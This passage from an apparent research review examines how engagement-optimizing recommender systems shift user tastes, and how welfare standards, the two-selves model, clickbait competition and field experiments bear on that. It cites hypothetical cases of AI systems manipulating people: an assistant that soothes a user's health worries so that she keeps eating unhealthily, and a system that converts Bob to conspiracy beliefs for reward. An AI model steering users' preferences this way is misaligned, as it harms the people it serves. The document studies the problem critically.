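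$$\theta=\psi=\sum_k \pi_k(\psi)\,w_k,$$

where $w_k$ is item $k$ and $\pi_k$ is the softmax probability of recommending it. The user's tastes have become the average of what the system shows her, and the estimate matches them exactly.

In one of their examples, the catalogue contains a pure jazz item, a pure pop item and an even blend, and a user's liking starts at 0.2 for jazz and 0.7 for pop. Solving the equation with their settings gives a resting point of about 0.61 for both. Her liking for jazz has roughly tripled, although the algorithm was not designed to increase it. An engineer would see that the system's predictions had become accurate and might conclude that it had discovered her tastes.

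How users' tastes change depends on how strongly the system favours items with high predicted ratings. As in Curmei and colleagues' simulations of mere exposure, recommending items at random moves everyone's tastes towards the average of the catalogue, while almost always recommending the item with the highest predicted rating moves each user's tastes towards a single item, so different users' tastes can end up far apart.

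Lankireddy and colleagues also state that every resting point is stable, which can't be right in general. With two opposite items, at +1 and −1, indifference between them is always a resting point, but once the softmax setting exceeds 1, any slight lean grows. At a setting of 2, the user's tastes end up near +0.96 or −0.96. If anything, this correction strengthens their warning about polarization.

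In the earlier illustration, the user must see the new item nine times before a myopic system will keep recommending it. Exploration, a bad early estimate or a paid promotion could cause those exposures. Tastes seem more likely to change this way than through a deliberate plan, at least for systems that optimize over short horizons. The changes are haphazard, however, because no one is choosing which tastes would produce the most engagement.

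### How hard the best plan is to find

Finding the most profitable way to change someone's tastes can be very hard. Agarwal and Brown (2022), in *Diversified Recommendations for Agents with Adaptive Preferences*, study a system that repeatedly shows a user a menu and lets her choose. Her chance of picking each item depends on the mix of items she has chosen so far, and what the company earns from each item can change unpredictably. No algorithm can guarantee that its average earnings will approach those of the best fixed way of choosing menus, even if it knows exactly how her preferences respond to her history. Some later rewards are available only if the system commits early to a course it can't reverse, and it can't know in advance which course that is.

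Learning how her preferences respond can also be slow. After a thousand choices, shifting the mix from mostly pop to mostly jazz takes more than a thousand more, and shifting it back takes even longer. If a system has to observe her at 50 mixes, each with at least half of her choices going to a single item that appears in none of the other mixes, their bound requires over 400 million choices.

The task becomes manageable if the system aims only for mixes of items that it can bring about whatever the user's history. If the user is willing enough to try every item, these include nearly all highly varied mixes. Agarwal and Brown see this as a reason for the company to offer variety in its own interest, because a user deep in a "rabbit hole" may be hard to draw back out.

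Their follow-up, *Online Recommendations for Agents with Discounted Adaptive Preferences* (2024), models users whose memory of old choices fades. Finding the best mix of items that sustains itself is NP-hard in general, even when rewards never change. But preferences that follow mere exposure are among the easiest to steer. If an item's appeal rises roughly in proportion to its familiarity, an efficient algorithm can steer the user towards almost any mix, provided her memory is long but not unlimited.

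Hwang and colleagues give another reason not to rely on computational hardness. In their model, where the influence of past recommendations fades geometrically, repeating one well-chosen block of recommendations does nearly as well as the best sequence for the whole horizon, if the block is long compared with the user's memory. A system can therefore try blocks and improve them as it goes, although computing the best block may still be hard.

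These hardness results concern finding the best possible policy in the worst case, and most assume the system learns from a single user. A company has millions of users and only needs a policy that beats its current one. The learner in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation found its three phases by training on many short sessions, which a large platform could also do. So the difficulty of finding an optimal policy gives users some protection against perfectly planned cultivation, but rather little against cultivation that is merely profitable.

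### Users who click less

Most of these models treat the user as passive, but *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) lets her resist. Her opinion is a number between −1 and 1, which updates to a weighted average of her original opinion, her friends' current opinions and, if she clicks, the recommendation. Whenever her opinion is further from the original than she tolerates, she cuts her chance of clicking by a fixed factor.

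Suppose a user has no friends in the network, her opinion starts at 0, and the platform always recommends content at 1. Let her original opinion, her current opinion and the recommendation have weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If she always clicks, her opinion settles at 0.57. If she stops clicking, it moves halfway back to 0 at each step. If she halves her chance of clicking each time her opinion is at 0.2 or higher, that chance falls to about 3% after five halvings.

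Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that the user's chance of clicking goes to zero if the recommendations and her friends' opinions are far enough from her own. The recommender then no longer affects her directly, though it can still influence her through friends who click. She is better off if keeping her opinion matters enough to her relative to what she gets from the content. The platform loses her clicks, so for a company considering cultivation, she is similar to a user who leaves.

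The defence depends on her remembering what she originally thought. If she compared her opinion with last month's instead, a slow enough shift would never exceed her tolerance. The rule is also drastic, since her chance of clicking never recovers, even after her opinion returns to where it started. People often want their opinions and tastes to develop, so many would have no reason to follow the rule.

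### Evidence from a working platform

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized field experiment on a platform that ran a temporary content moderation campaign to promote social good. The campaign changed what people engaged with, and the recommender learned from that behaviour and changed the mix of content categories in their feeds. The campaign increased engagement, and the increase lasted after it ended.

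This is good evidence that a brief push can have lasting effects through a system not designed to plan ahead, but much weaker evidence that anyone's tastes changed. The researchers distinguish the recommender's adaptation from persuasion or novelty by using changes in exposure, in the make-up of feeds and in how often people acted on what they saw. They also suggest that platforms could use such campaigns to identify latent preferences, which would make the result exploration by the system, or discovery by the user, more than cultivation of new tastes.

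A platform could separate these explanations by deleting the campaign period from the recommender's training data for a random half of the users. If their engagement fell back to its old level, the recommender had learned about users who hadn't changed. If they kept seeking out the promoted content, the campaign had changed them. Ratings after each item would then help show whether they had come to enjoy the content more or had only discovered that they already liked it.

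## Engagement-optimal and welfare-optimal policies compared

Even if a platform knows exactly how its recommendations have changed a user's tastes, it still has to choose which of her tastes to use when judging whether she is better off, because she might be glad of a change that she would have dreaded at the start.

Two cases show how much the choice matters. One listener used to rate jazz at 2 and pop at 6. After months of hearing jazz in her app, she rates it at 9 and still rates pop at 6. Another listener used to spend an hour on the app in the evening. He now opens it forty times a day, enjoys it less, and keeps meaning to cut down.

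### Five standards of welfare

The listener lost 4 units, judged by her initial tastes, each time a jazz track replaced a pop track, so the app harmed her even though she now loves jazz. The compulsive user's habit also counts as a harm if he would have disapproved of it beforehand. But by this standard, nobody can gain from learning to like something. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that an assistant that holds people to their present values may keep them from experiences that help them grow. The verdict also depends on when initial tastes are measured. If the compulsive user was already hooked when he joined the platform, his tastes at that point favour feeding the habit.

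The platform could instead judge its recommendations by the tastes each person would have had without the recommender. If the listener's friends would have won her over to jazz anyway, the app's jazz was good for her. The compulsive user's habit counts as a harm unless he would have picked it up elsewhere. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes limits on how much a system may change a person. One caps the distance, in total and at each step, between someone's expected tastes under the system and under a baseline policy. But tastes formed without the recommender have no special authority, because radio stations, advertisers and friends would have shaped them instead, perhaps for the worse.

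The listener is clearly better off when judged by later tastes, and so is the man with the compulsion if the platform infers his tastes from what he now chooses. A system can therefore do well by this standard just by making people easier to please. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical woman who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, so it supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up content.

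Measuring welfare by felt enjoyment gives the expected result in both cases, because the jazz eventually makes up for an early loss and the compulsion has made the app less fun. But by this measure, a compulsion that stays pleasant while someone neglects his friends does no harm. People also want things other than pleasure. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. If only enjoyment counts, his ambition is no reason to help him.

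What people endorse on reflection separates the two cases best, since she is glad to have come to jazz and he wishes he could stop. However, the app may have changed the mind he reflects with. Kanwal and Tran's formal version of this test measures how strongly someone, judging by her tastes at the end of the period, would prefer that things had gone differently. A system that changes those final tastes also changes the result, which is one reason to combine the test with limits on influence. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes, such as those that come from deliberating over all the information, from illegitimate ones that a system might ignore, but this helps only if someone can tell which changes are legitimate.

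*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* describes the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's compromise of weighing the values of a person's past, present and anticipated future selves. If only the listener's initial and later tastes count, jazz beats pop once her later tastes have more than four sevenths of the weight. Her ratings can't settle whether they should have that much, and someone could use the same weights to excuse a compulsion.

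### Rewards that change

Carroll and colleagues formalize the problem by adding the person's cognitive state $\theta_t$, which covers preferences, beliefs and moods, to the Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions. At step $t$ the world is in state $s_t$, the system takes action $a_t$, and a reward function scores the result. The action can change $\theta_t$, and each $\theta$ has its own reward function. Most of their candidate objectives select the policy with the highest expected total reward over the horizon, but they differ in which $\theta$'s reward function they use. If no policy is best under every $\theta$ the person could reach, the problem is normatively ambiguous, and choosing a policy requires a value judgement.

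In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer. Bob would never currently want to see them, even if he later became a believer, but once he believes them he would always want to see them. If the system adds up his reactions as they occur, the total is −100 units after the first showing, zero after the second and positive from the third. The system therefore converts him whenever the horizon is longer than two steps.

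The recommender's influence can seem desirable if the same numbers describe a different situation. The same mathematics could describe an acquired taste for jazz and an acquired belief in conspiracies, so a better algorithm can't determine which tastes should count.

The researchers compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Whose tastes score each step | What can go wrong |
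|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that moment | It pays to shift tastes, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | The system can ignore all earlier objections, so influence can pay even with one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock in old tastes, or push the poet into a life he comes to hate |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had if the system did nothing | It gives no credit for helping someone improve on that path, and can still push the poet |
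| Constrained real-time | The person's at that moment, but the system may not alter how tastes evolve | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | It favours clickbait |
| Privileged | One set of tastes chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and it can still push people away from those tastes |
| ParetoUD | All the tastes the person could reach | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

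The poet example shows why ignoring changes in taste doesn't remove the incentive to cause them. The best policy judged by his initial ambition is to keep encouraging him, so the system does this even after he becomes a poet and loses 10 units at every step as measured by his new tastes.

Changing the horizon doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues consider a person who can switch once, irreversibly, from one set of tastes to another. They prove that if the average reward after the switch is higher than the best available without it, a system that maximizes real-time reward will cause the switch once its horizon is long enough. The cultivation threshold for jazz involves the same trade-off. Yet a short horizon encourages clickbait, which attracts clicks at first but erodes trust later, and avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

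*Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (2019) models a milder version with two kinds of content. "Chocolate" is immediately engaging but reduces engagement over time, while "kale" is less engaging at first but increases engagement over time. Kale is the better recommendation when a user's satisfaction is low, and chocolate is better once satisfaction rises above some level. A far-sighted system therefore improves on one that recommends only chocolate, but it still raises users' satisfaction partly so that it can recommend chocolate later.

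Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, a rule that allows a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction by every set of tastes the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it picks one that can't be improved by some of those sets of tastes without becoming worse by others. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes, so the rule would often recommend doing nothing. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative, and add that if no action is clearly good, people should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all.

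Whether a feed's recommendations pass depends a lot on what inaction means. If it means silence, worth 0 to the listener, a year of jazz passes, because a jazz track is worth 2 by her old tastes and 9 by her new ones. If it means she plays pop for herself, worth 6 by either set of tastes, the jazz fails because it is worth less than pop by her old tastes.

### Two selves and one session

Engagement and welfare can also diverge when tastes stay the same. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a user with an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a deliberate self, which looks ahead. The researchers treat the deliberate self's preferences as the user's real ones, which is close to the standard of reflective endorsement. They assume that the platform wants to make users happy but sees only their behavior.

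A session is a stream of items. While the deliberate self is interested, each item is worth $\bar v$ to it on average. After each item, it stays interested with probability $q$; otherwise it loses interest, and later items are worth nothing to it. The user could have spent the time each item takes on something else worth $W$. Each item also appeals to the impulsive self with probability $p$, in which case the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ moreishness, by analogy with wanting another potato chip.

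The session therefore has two phases. The deliberate self stays interested for $1/(1-q)$ items on average and gains $\bar v-W$ from each. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for another $p/(1-p)$ items on average, each of which costs her $W$. Her expected utility $S$ and session length $T$ are

$$\mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p},\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

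The deliberate self foresees all this and doesn't open the app if the expected utility is negative, in which case both quantities are zero.

Let $\bar v=2$ and $W=1$, and start with $q=0.8$ and no pull. The platform can lengthen sessions by raising the pull or by offering content that holds the deliberate self's interest for longer.

| Average session length, in items | 5 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
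| Pull $p$, if $q$ stays at 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 5/6 |
| Utility | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Lasting interest $q$, if there is no pull | 0.8 | 5/6 | 8/9 | 0.9 |
| Utility | 5 | 6 | 9 | 10 |

The average session grows by the same amount in both cases, but utility falls to zero in one and doubles in the other. A platform that takes longer sessions as a sign of happier users would count both as improvements. If the platform raises the pull even slightly above 5/6, the user stops opening the app, and her use drops from ten items a session to none. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only the pull varies, engagement always peaks where utility reaches zero.

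More detailed session data help only a little. For the same average length, sessions vary less when some of them come from pull, so the platform might notice a difference in the spread. But swapping the values of $p$ and $q$ leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged. Sessions average eight items both with $q=0.8$ and $p=0.75$ and with the values reversed, but the user gains 2 units in the first case and nothing in the second. The value of the content doesn't affect session length once she has opened the app. At a pull of 0.8, raising $\bar v$ from 2 to 3 increases her utility from 1 to 6, but sessions still average nine items.

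Content that is hard to put down may also be better, so pull isn't always bad. Suppose $\bar v = 2+p$, so that it rises with the pull. The user then does best at a pull of about 0.55, where she gains 6.5 units from sessions of about six items. Engagement is highest at a pull of about 0.9, where sessions last fourteen or fifteen items and she gains nothing. Up to 0.55, a platform that raises engagement by increasing the pull also helps her.

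These results assume that the user correctly predicts her own lapses. If she underestimated the app's pull, she would keep opening it even after it began doing her more harm than good, so the engagement-optimal policy could leave her worse off than if she had never used it. The model also leaves out any effect of past use on later enjoyment or craving, and it assumes that her deliberate self is right about what is good for her.

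Engagement can also mislead simply because the platform doesn't know who likes what. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) considers a platform that shows two items at a time to users who mostly prefer popular content. If users who prefer niche content are rare enough, always showing two popular items maximizes engagement. In one case of the model, replacing one popular item with a niche item cuts a typical user's chance of choosing anything from 67% to 58%. The platform therefore never shows the niche item, even to the few users who would love it.

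### When creators respond

So far the content has been fixed, but creators also adapt to what the platform rewards. In *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024), creators compete for recommendations and can raise engagement through quality, which users like, or through tricks such as sensational wording, which users dislike. Tricks take less effort than quality. The platform recommends the most engaging item that is still good enough to keep the user from leaving.

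If all users tolerate tricks equally and would get some value even from effortless content, ranking by engagement leaves them worse off than recommending at random. Suppose effortless content is worth 1 unit to a user and adding tricks takes creators no effort. Under random recommendation, extra effort doesn't win a creator more viewers, so creators make none and the user gets 1 unit. Under engagement ranking, a creator who left the user with any net value could lose that user to a rival with more tricks, so creators add tricks until the user gets no net value.

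The result doesn't hold for every audience. With two kinds of user, either engagement ranking or random recommendation can be better. In the paper's examples, engagement ranking is better when the two kinds have fairly similar tolerance for tricks, and random recommendation is better when their tolerance differs widely. If effortless content is worth nothing to users, both methods give them zero welfare.

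Ranking by engagement can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality when users' tolerance varies widely, because creators aim at narrow groups and have less reason to invest in quality. A platform would struggle to act on this, since it can't observe quality directly.

The model also implies that better content tends to contain more tricks, because creators need quality to keep users who dislike the tricks. Immorlica and colleagues tested this on tweets rated by 1,730 people. Angrier tweets had slightly more likes (a correlation of 0.13 in Twitter's engagement-based feed and 0.09 in the chronological one). This is only weak support for the model because likes are a doubtful measure of quality and anger may itself attract likes.

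Chen, Li and Preuss (2026), in *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, find a case in which an advertising-funded platform and its viewers want the same content. If the platform knows exactly how much each viewer values quality, it earns the most by maximizing the value it creates for viewers and then showing enough adverts to offset all of that value. The content is what a planner working for viewers would choose, but viewers get no net benefit. When viewers' valuations are private, the platform can't capture the full value, and its choice of content may differ from the planner's.

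In their model, it can also be worthwhile to show people posts they don't enjoy. Those people are worse off, but the extra audience encourages the creator to do better work for everyone else.

*Auctioning Attention on Social Networks* (Lee and Sundaram, 2026) compares feeds when people scroll too far. Each further post takes more attention than the last, but users count only a fraction $\beta$ of that attention when deciding whether to continue. They view the next post if their interest in the current one is at least $\beta$ times the attention the next one takes. In the simulations on artificial networks, the attention needed to view the post in position $R$ is $((R-1)/2)^2$.

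A user with $\beta=0.4$ whose feed contains only posts that interest her by 1 unit sees four posts, even though the fourth has a disutility of 2.25. Her net gain is 0.5. If the third post interests her by only 0.5, she stops after it, and leaving earlier raises her net gain to 1.25.

One of the simulated feeds uses this tactic, showing the most interesting posts first and then a dull one when further scrolling would leave the user worse off. The researchers compared it with a feed ordered purely by interest, one ordered by social quality (such as freedom from misinformation), and one in which users bid for places in their followers' feeds. At moderate values of $\beta$, the feed with the dull post was best for consumers, while the one ordered by interest got the most views and encouraged overconsumption. At $\beta=1$, users already stopped at the right point, and at very low values they viewed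 almost everything, so the choice of feed made little difference to them.

In simulations on a network of 1,005 email users, the auction gave creators 36.3% more value on average than the other feeds, but it did not solve overconsumption. The simulations keep the network, the creators' strategies and the users' attention fixed, whereas real users might learn to scroll past dull posts or switch to an app that doesn't show them.

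### Process by process

The comparison below uses the report's earlier numerical examples. It assumes that the horizon is long, that the system has an exact model of how the user reacts, and that only a myopic system discounts the future. Welfare means the user's total felt enjoyment or mood, minus the value of her time in the adaptation case.

That subtraction matters a great deal in the adaptation example. Suppose the listener's time is worth 1 unit per track elsewhere, which is also the level of enjoyment below which she leaves. The app that plays its best music from the start then gives her a net gain of 12.8 units over eight tracks. The app that holds back its best music keeps her for 21 tracks, but her net gain is zero, as it is under the policy that keeps the user longest in the two-selves model.

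The adaptation example covers one session and uses a single baseline for all music. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) models each item as growing tiresome separately and recovering when the system stops showing it, which would favour rotation. With Curmei and colleagues' fixed baseline, all three policies are the same.

A different standard of welfare would change other entries. If we judged welfare by the listener's initial tastes, the app should never play the new item or the jazz track, so the myopic policy would be best for her in the mere exposure and inverted U cases.

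| Process and assumptions | Myopic policy | Engagement-optimal policy | Welfare-optimal policy | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure. A familiar item is worth 6; a new one starts at 2 and climbs towards 9. Engagement equals enjoyment, and she never leaves. | Always the familiar item | The new item, if there is time for at least 21 showings | The same as engagement-optimal | Engagement and welfare agree; myopic differs |
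| Inverted U. A jazz track's value starts at 2, peaks at 3.8 and then falls; pop is always worth 3. Engagement equals enjoyment, plays have no pauses between them, and she never leaves. | Always pop | The jazz track ten times, then pop | The same as engagement-optimal | Engagement and welfare agree; myopic differs |
| Adaptation. Her baseline starts at 5 and closes a fifth of the gap to each track's quality, which can't exceed 10. She leaves when enjoyment drops below 1. Engagement is the number of plays, but the myopic system maximizes enjoyment of the next track. | The best track every time | Start at quality 6 and raise it by 0.2 per track | The best track every time, until she leaves | Myopic and welfare agree; engagement differs |
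| Conditioning. Scrolling follows surprise, and disappointments count half as much as pleasant surprises. Enjoyment depends only on how many good items she gets. | A good item every time | A good item half the time, over more than about 50 steps | A good item every time | Myopic and welfare agree; engagement differs |
| Opponent process. Each session gives 5 units of pleasure and an after-reaction that costs 8 in total; further use masks a fifth of it. Engagement is use. | Use at every step | Use at every step | Never start; or use every third step, if small after-reactions do little harm | Myopic and engagement agree; welfare differs |

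## Whether engagement signals track impulse or endorsement

In the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a platform can't tell from session lengths whether people stayed because the content was good or because they couldn't stop, so it needs other evidence to separate impulsive choices from those people endorse on reflection. If clicks and watch time mostly record impulse, people should use an app more than they say they want to, and cut down when they can commit to limits in advance. Their feeds should also differ when the platform chooses content by asking them what they want to see.

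None of these observations is conclusive alone. People may exaggerate their good intentions, or try a time limit because a researcher suggested it. A feed may also differ from what they want because the platform predicts badly.

### Limits people set for themselves

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram adverts and recorded their phone use, focusing on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together averaged 153 minutes a day. A randomly chosen group could set a daily time limit for each app. Changes took effect the next day, and in most cases users couldn't override a limit once they reached it. They weren't paid to set limits, but 78% set ones that constrained their use and kept using the limits until the end of the study. The group's average use fell by 22 minutes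 a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks.

Someone whose use always matched her plans would have no reason to set such a limit. Participants were also willing to give up $4.20 on average for three weeks of access to the feature, so they probably weren't just humouring the researchers. But they were guided during the surveys to set limits that matched their stated ideal, and Allcott and colleagues expect that the feature alone would have had a smaller effect. Only 5% of the sample were already using an app to limit their phone use.

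A separate treatment tested for habit. For three weeks, some participants earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their app use, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day. They still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that.

The paper's best-known figure, that self-control problems cause 31% of use, comes from a model that combines both results. Ahead of time, a user values spending $x_t$ hours on the apps at $u_t(x_t;s_t)$, where $s_t$ is a stock of past use that makes present use more appealing. When the time comes, she chooses as if the value were higher:

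$$u_t(x_t;s_t)+\gamma x_t,\qquad s_{t+1}=\rho\,(s_t+x_t).$$

Here $\gamma$ is temptation, the extra value an hour seems to have in the moment, which the researchers put at $1.09. $\rho$ determines how much of the stock carries over.

Without habit, removing temptation would cut use by about 24 minutes a day, the measured effect of the limits in one three-week period. Habit makes the reduction larger because using the apps less today also weakens demand for them tomorrow. The reduction grows until it levels off at 48 minutes a day, or 31% of total use.

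About half of the 31% is therefore a forecast. During the experiment, the effect of the limits shrank slightly, although the model predicted it would grow. Allcott and colleagues note this discrepancy and suggest that people's motivation may have faded or that habits respond differently to limits than to payments.

Other assumptions probably make the estimate too low. The main version of the model assumes that the limits removed all temptation, so if they removed only part of it, temptation is stronger than $1.09 an hour. Self-control problems also account for more use in most alternative versions of the model, and when the sample is weighted to resemble American adults. The experiment directly supports about 16%, and 31% is a reasonable long-run estimate if habits work as the model assumes.

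Participants vary widely around the average. Self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of use a day for roughly a quarter of them, but more than 100 minutes for 13%. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment, reports that about 42% of participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. It also stresses that people can overuse a product and still get a lot of value from it. In a simple version of the model without habit, the overuse costs each person only about 22 cents a day, because people don't place much value on the last few minutes of use.

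The participants had some insight into their own lapses. Even after a reminder of their recent use, people in the control group underestimated their use over the next three weeks by about 4%, which is fairly close to the accurate foresight that the two-selves model assumes.

The result gives only the share of total time that people would rather not have spent, but ranking posts requires data on which ones took up that time.

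### Asking people about each post

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked 806 Twitter users about individual tweets. In February 2023, the users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown them and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. They then read the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Because they answered while looking at the tweet, their answers depend less on memory than answers to surveys that ask people whether they regret the past month's use.

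Overall, people rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking slightly higher than the latest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. The ranking selected tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). Readers felt angrier after reading them, though also a little happier. Twitter's experiments had found that this ranking increased time spent on the platform, so more use did not mean that people were getting the political tweets they said they wanted.

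The overall result is evidence against the view that engagement ranking mainly exploits impulse, although the advantage is tiny for a system that predicts ten kinds of engagement. The political result fits that view better, but the system could also have ranked unwanted tweets at the top because its predictions were poor.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by the answers and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. However, almost all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The feed also contained fewer tweets from political opponents. People seem to endorse some of their partisanship, so a feed built on what they say they want could narrow their political reading.

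That conclusion is tentative because engagement ranking had already picked about half of the available tweets, and civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility towards opponents without increasing exposure to the reader's own side.

### Replies and hostile posts

Some kinds of engagement may be better guides to users' values than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the feeds of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) with the users' own values, such as tradition, caring and personal freedom. A language model labelled the values each post expressed. Posts from accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the posts that X's algorithm promoted from those accounts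 ran slightly against their values, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

People's likes and reposts correlated with their values, at between 0.22 and 0.41 in both parties. Their replies showed almost no correlation, at −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. People often reply to a post because they object to it, so a system that treats those replies as interest will show them more posts they object to. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

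This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The data on personal engagement contain 961 actions by 149 people, so if 6.8% of the actions were replies, there were only about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs experimental testing.

The finding also complicates the idea that slower actions are better evidence of what people want. Writing a reply takes more thought than liking a post, yet likes matched people's values better. Someone may also be glad she argued with a post but not want to see more posts like it.

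Hostile posts seem to hold attention. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, hid toxic posts and comments at random on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. 742 users installed a browser extension that did this for six weeks in the summer of 2022 (ProMarket, *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media*, 2025). Seeing less toxic content led people to spend less time on the platforms, see fewer adverts and post less toxic content themselves.

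The researchers randomized what people saw, so this is good evidence that toxicity increases engagement. But a drop in use doesn't show that people preferred the cleaner feed, since hiding good posts should also reduce use. The researchers therefore ran a survey experiment, which suggested that toxic posts make people curious and that engagement and welfare can diverge. Similarly, the companion chatbots' "one more thing" message made people curious enough to stay without making them expect more fun.

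### Algorithms trained on hurried choices

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which participants chose among films recommended by strangers. The strangers' names suggested that they belonged either to the participant's own social group or to another. Participants favoured recommendations from their own group, especially when the researchers rushed them. An algorithm trained on the rushed choices was more biased against the other group than one trained on the unhurried choices.

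Their model shows how this happens. If a post is worth $u$ to a user, her chance of clicking is

$$\Pr(\text{click})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u(1-b_f g)}},$$

where $g$ is 1 for a post from the other group and 0 for one from her own. The bias $b_f$ is larger when she chooses fast. Suppose it is 0.1 when she takes her time and 0.5 when she hurries. For posts worth 1 unit, she clicks on 73% of those from her own group. She clicks on 71% of equally good posts from the other group if she takes her time, but only 62% if she hurries. An algorithm that learns from the hurried clicks will treat those posts as if they were worth half as much. (The formula works only for posts she likes. If $u$ is negative, the bias makes her more likely to click on the other group's posts.)

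Prediction can also magnify a small bias. Suppose users click on 51% of posts from their own group and 50% of posts from the other, with click rates for individual posts ranging from 30% to 70%. Ranking posts by their true click rates would mix the two groups almost evenly, but an algorithm that predicted clicks only from each post's group would put every post from the user's own group first.

Agan and colleagues also audited two Facebook algorithms. News Feed learns from people's reactions while scrolling, which tend to be automatic, and People You May Know learns from their decisions about whom to add as a friend. In the United States, News Feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower than users' stated interest in them would justify. Posts by friends of the same race in the bottom quarter of stated interest ranked nearly as high as posts by friends of another race in the second quarter.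 The researchers found the same pattern between Hindus and Muslims in India, but no detectable bias in People You May Know in either country.

The two algorithms differ in other ways, so the audit is weaker evidence about speed than the laboratory experiment. The audit also found that News Feed's rankings were positively correlated with what users said they wanted to see, so engagement still carried information about their wishes.

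One objection is that people may have overstated their interest in posts by friends of another race to appear unprejudiced. Agan and colleagues reply that participants didn't know the study was about discrimination, and that the same pretence should have produced an apparent bias in People You May Know. This reply is good but incomplete, because people may find it easier to claim an interest in a friend's post than in befriending a stranger.

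Stated wishes reduced favouritism towards one's own group in the Facebook audit but may have increased it in the Twitter study. Milli and colleagues suggest that political favouritism may be more deliberate than favouritism by race or religion. If so, slowing people down would remove some biases from a feed but not others.

### Recommending what people ideally want

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, built recommenders for actual and ideal preferences. They asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles and how much they would "ideally" want to. They used the answers to train models that predict both ratings from a person's reactions to other articles. In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 articles and then received one recommendation from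 the remaining ten, chosen by the actual-preference model, by the ideal-preference model or at random.

The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles. Participants could accept the recommended article or take a random one, but afterwards everyone read the recommended article, so the ratings don't come only from people who wanted it.

| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
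|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (1–7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (1–7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent (1–7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again (1–7) | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month, on average | 1.84 | 2.19 |

Users enjoyed the actual-preference model's recommendations more and clicked on them more, but afterwards they endorsed the ideal-preference model's recommendations more. In this experiment, engagement tracked enjoyment, which is good for users, but not what they approved of on reflection.

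Stated ideals may be aspirational. Someone can sincerely want to be a person who reads about pensions and still find the articles a chore. The ratings given after reading are partial evidence against this, because people still felt their time was better spent on the ideal-preference model's recommendations. But that model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the other was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal. Readers may have said the finance article made them better off because they believed that sort of article should.

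The commercial case for serving ideal preferences is weaker still. Participants did not have to pay, and people who say after one article that they would use a service again might not do so after fifty. The difference in their stated willingness to use it again was small, at 0.18 points out of 7. Allcott and colleagues' time limits are better evidence of endorsement, because the people who set limits were then subject to them.

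### Surveys and quality ratings in ranking

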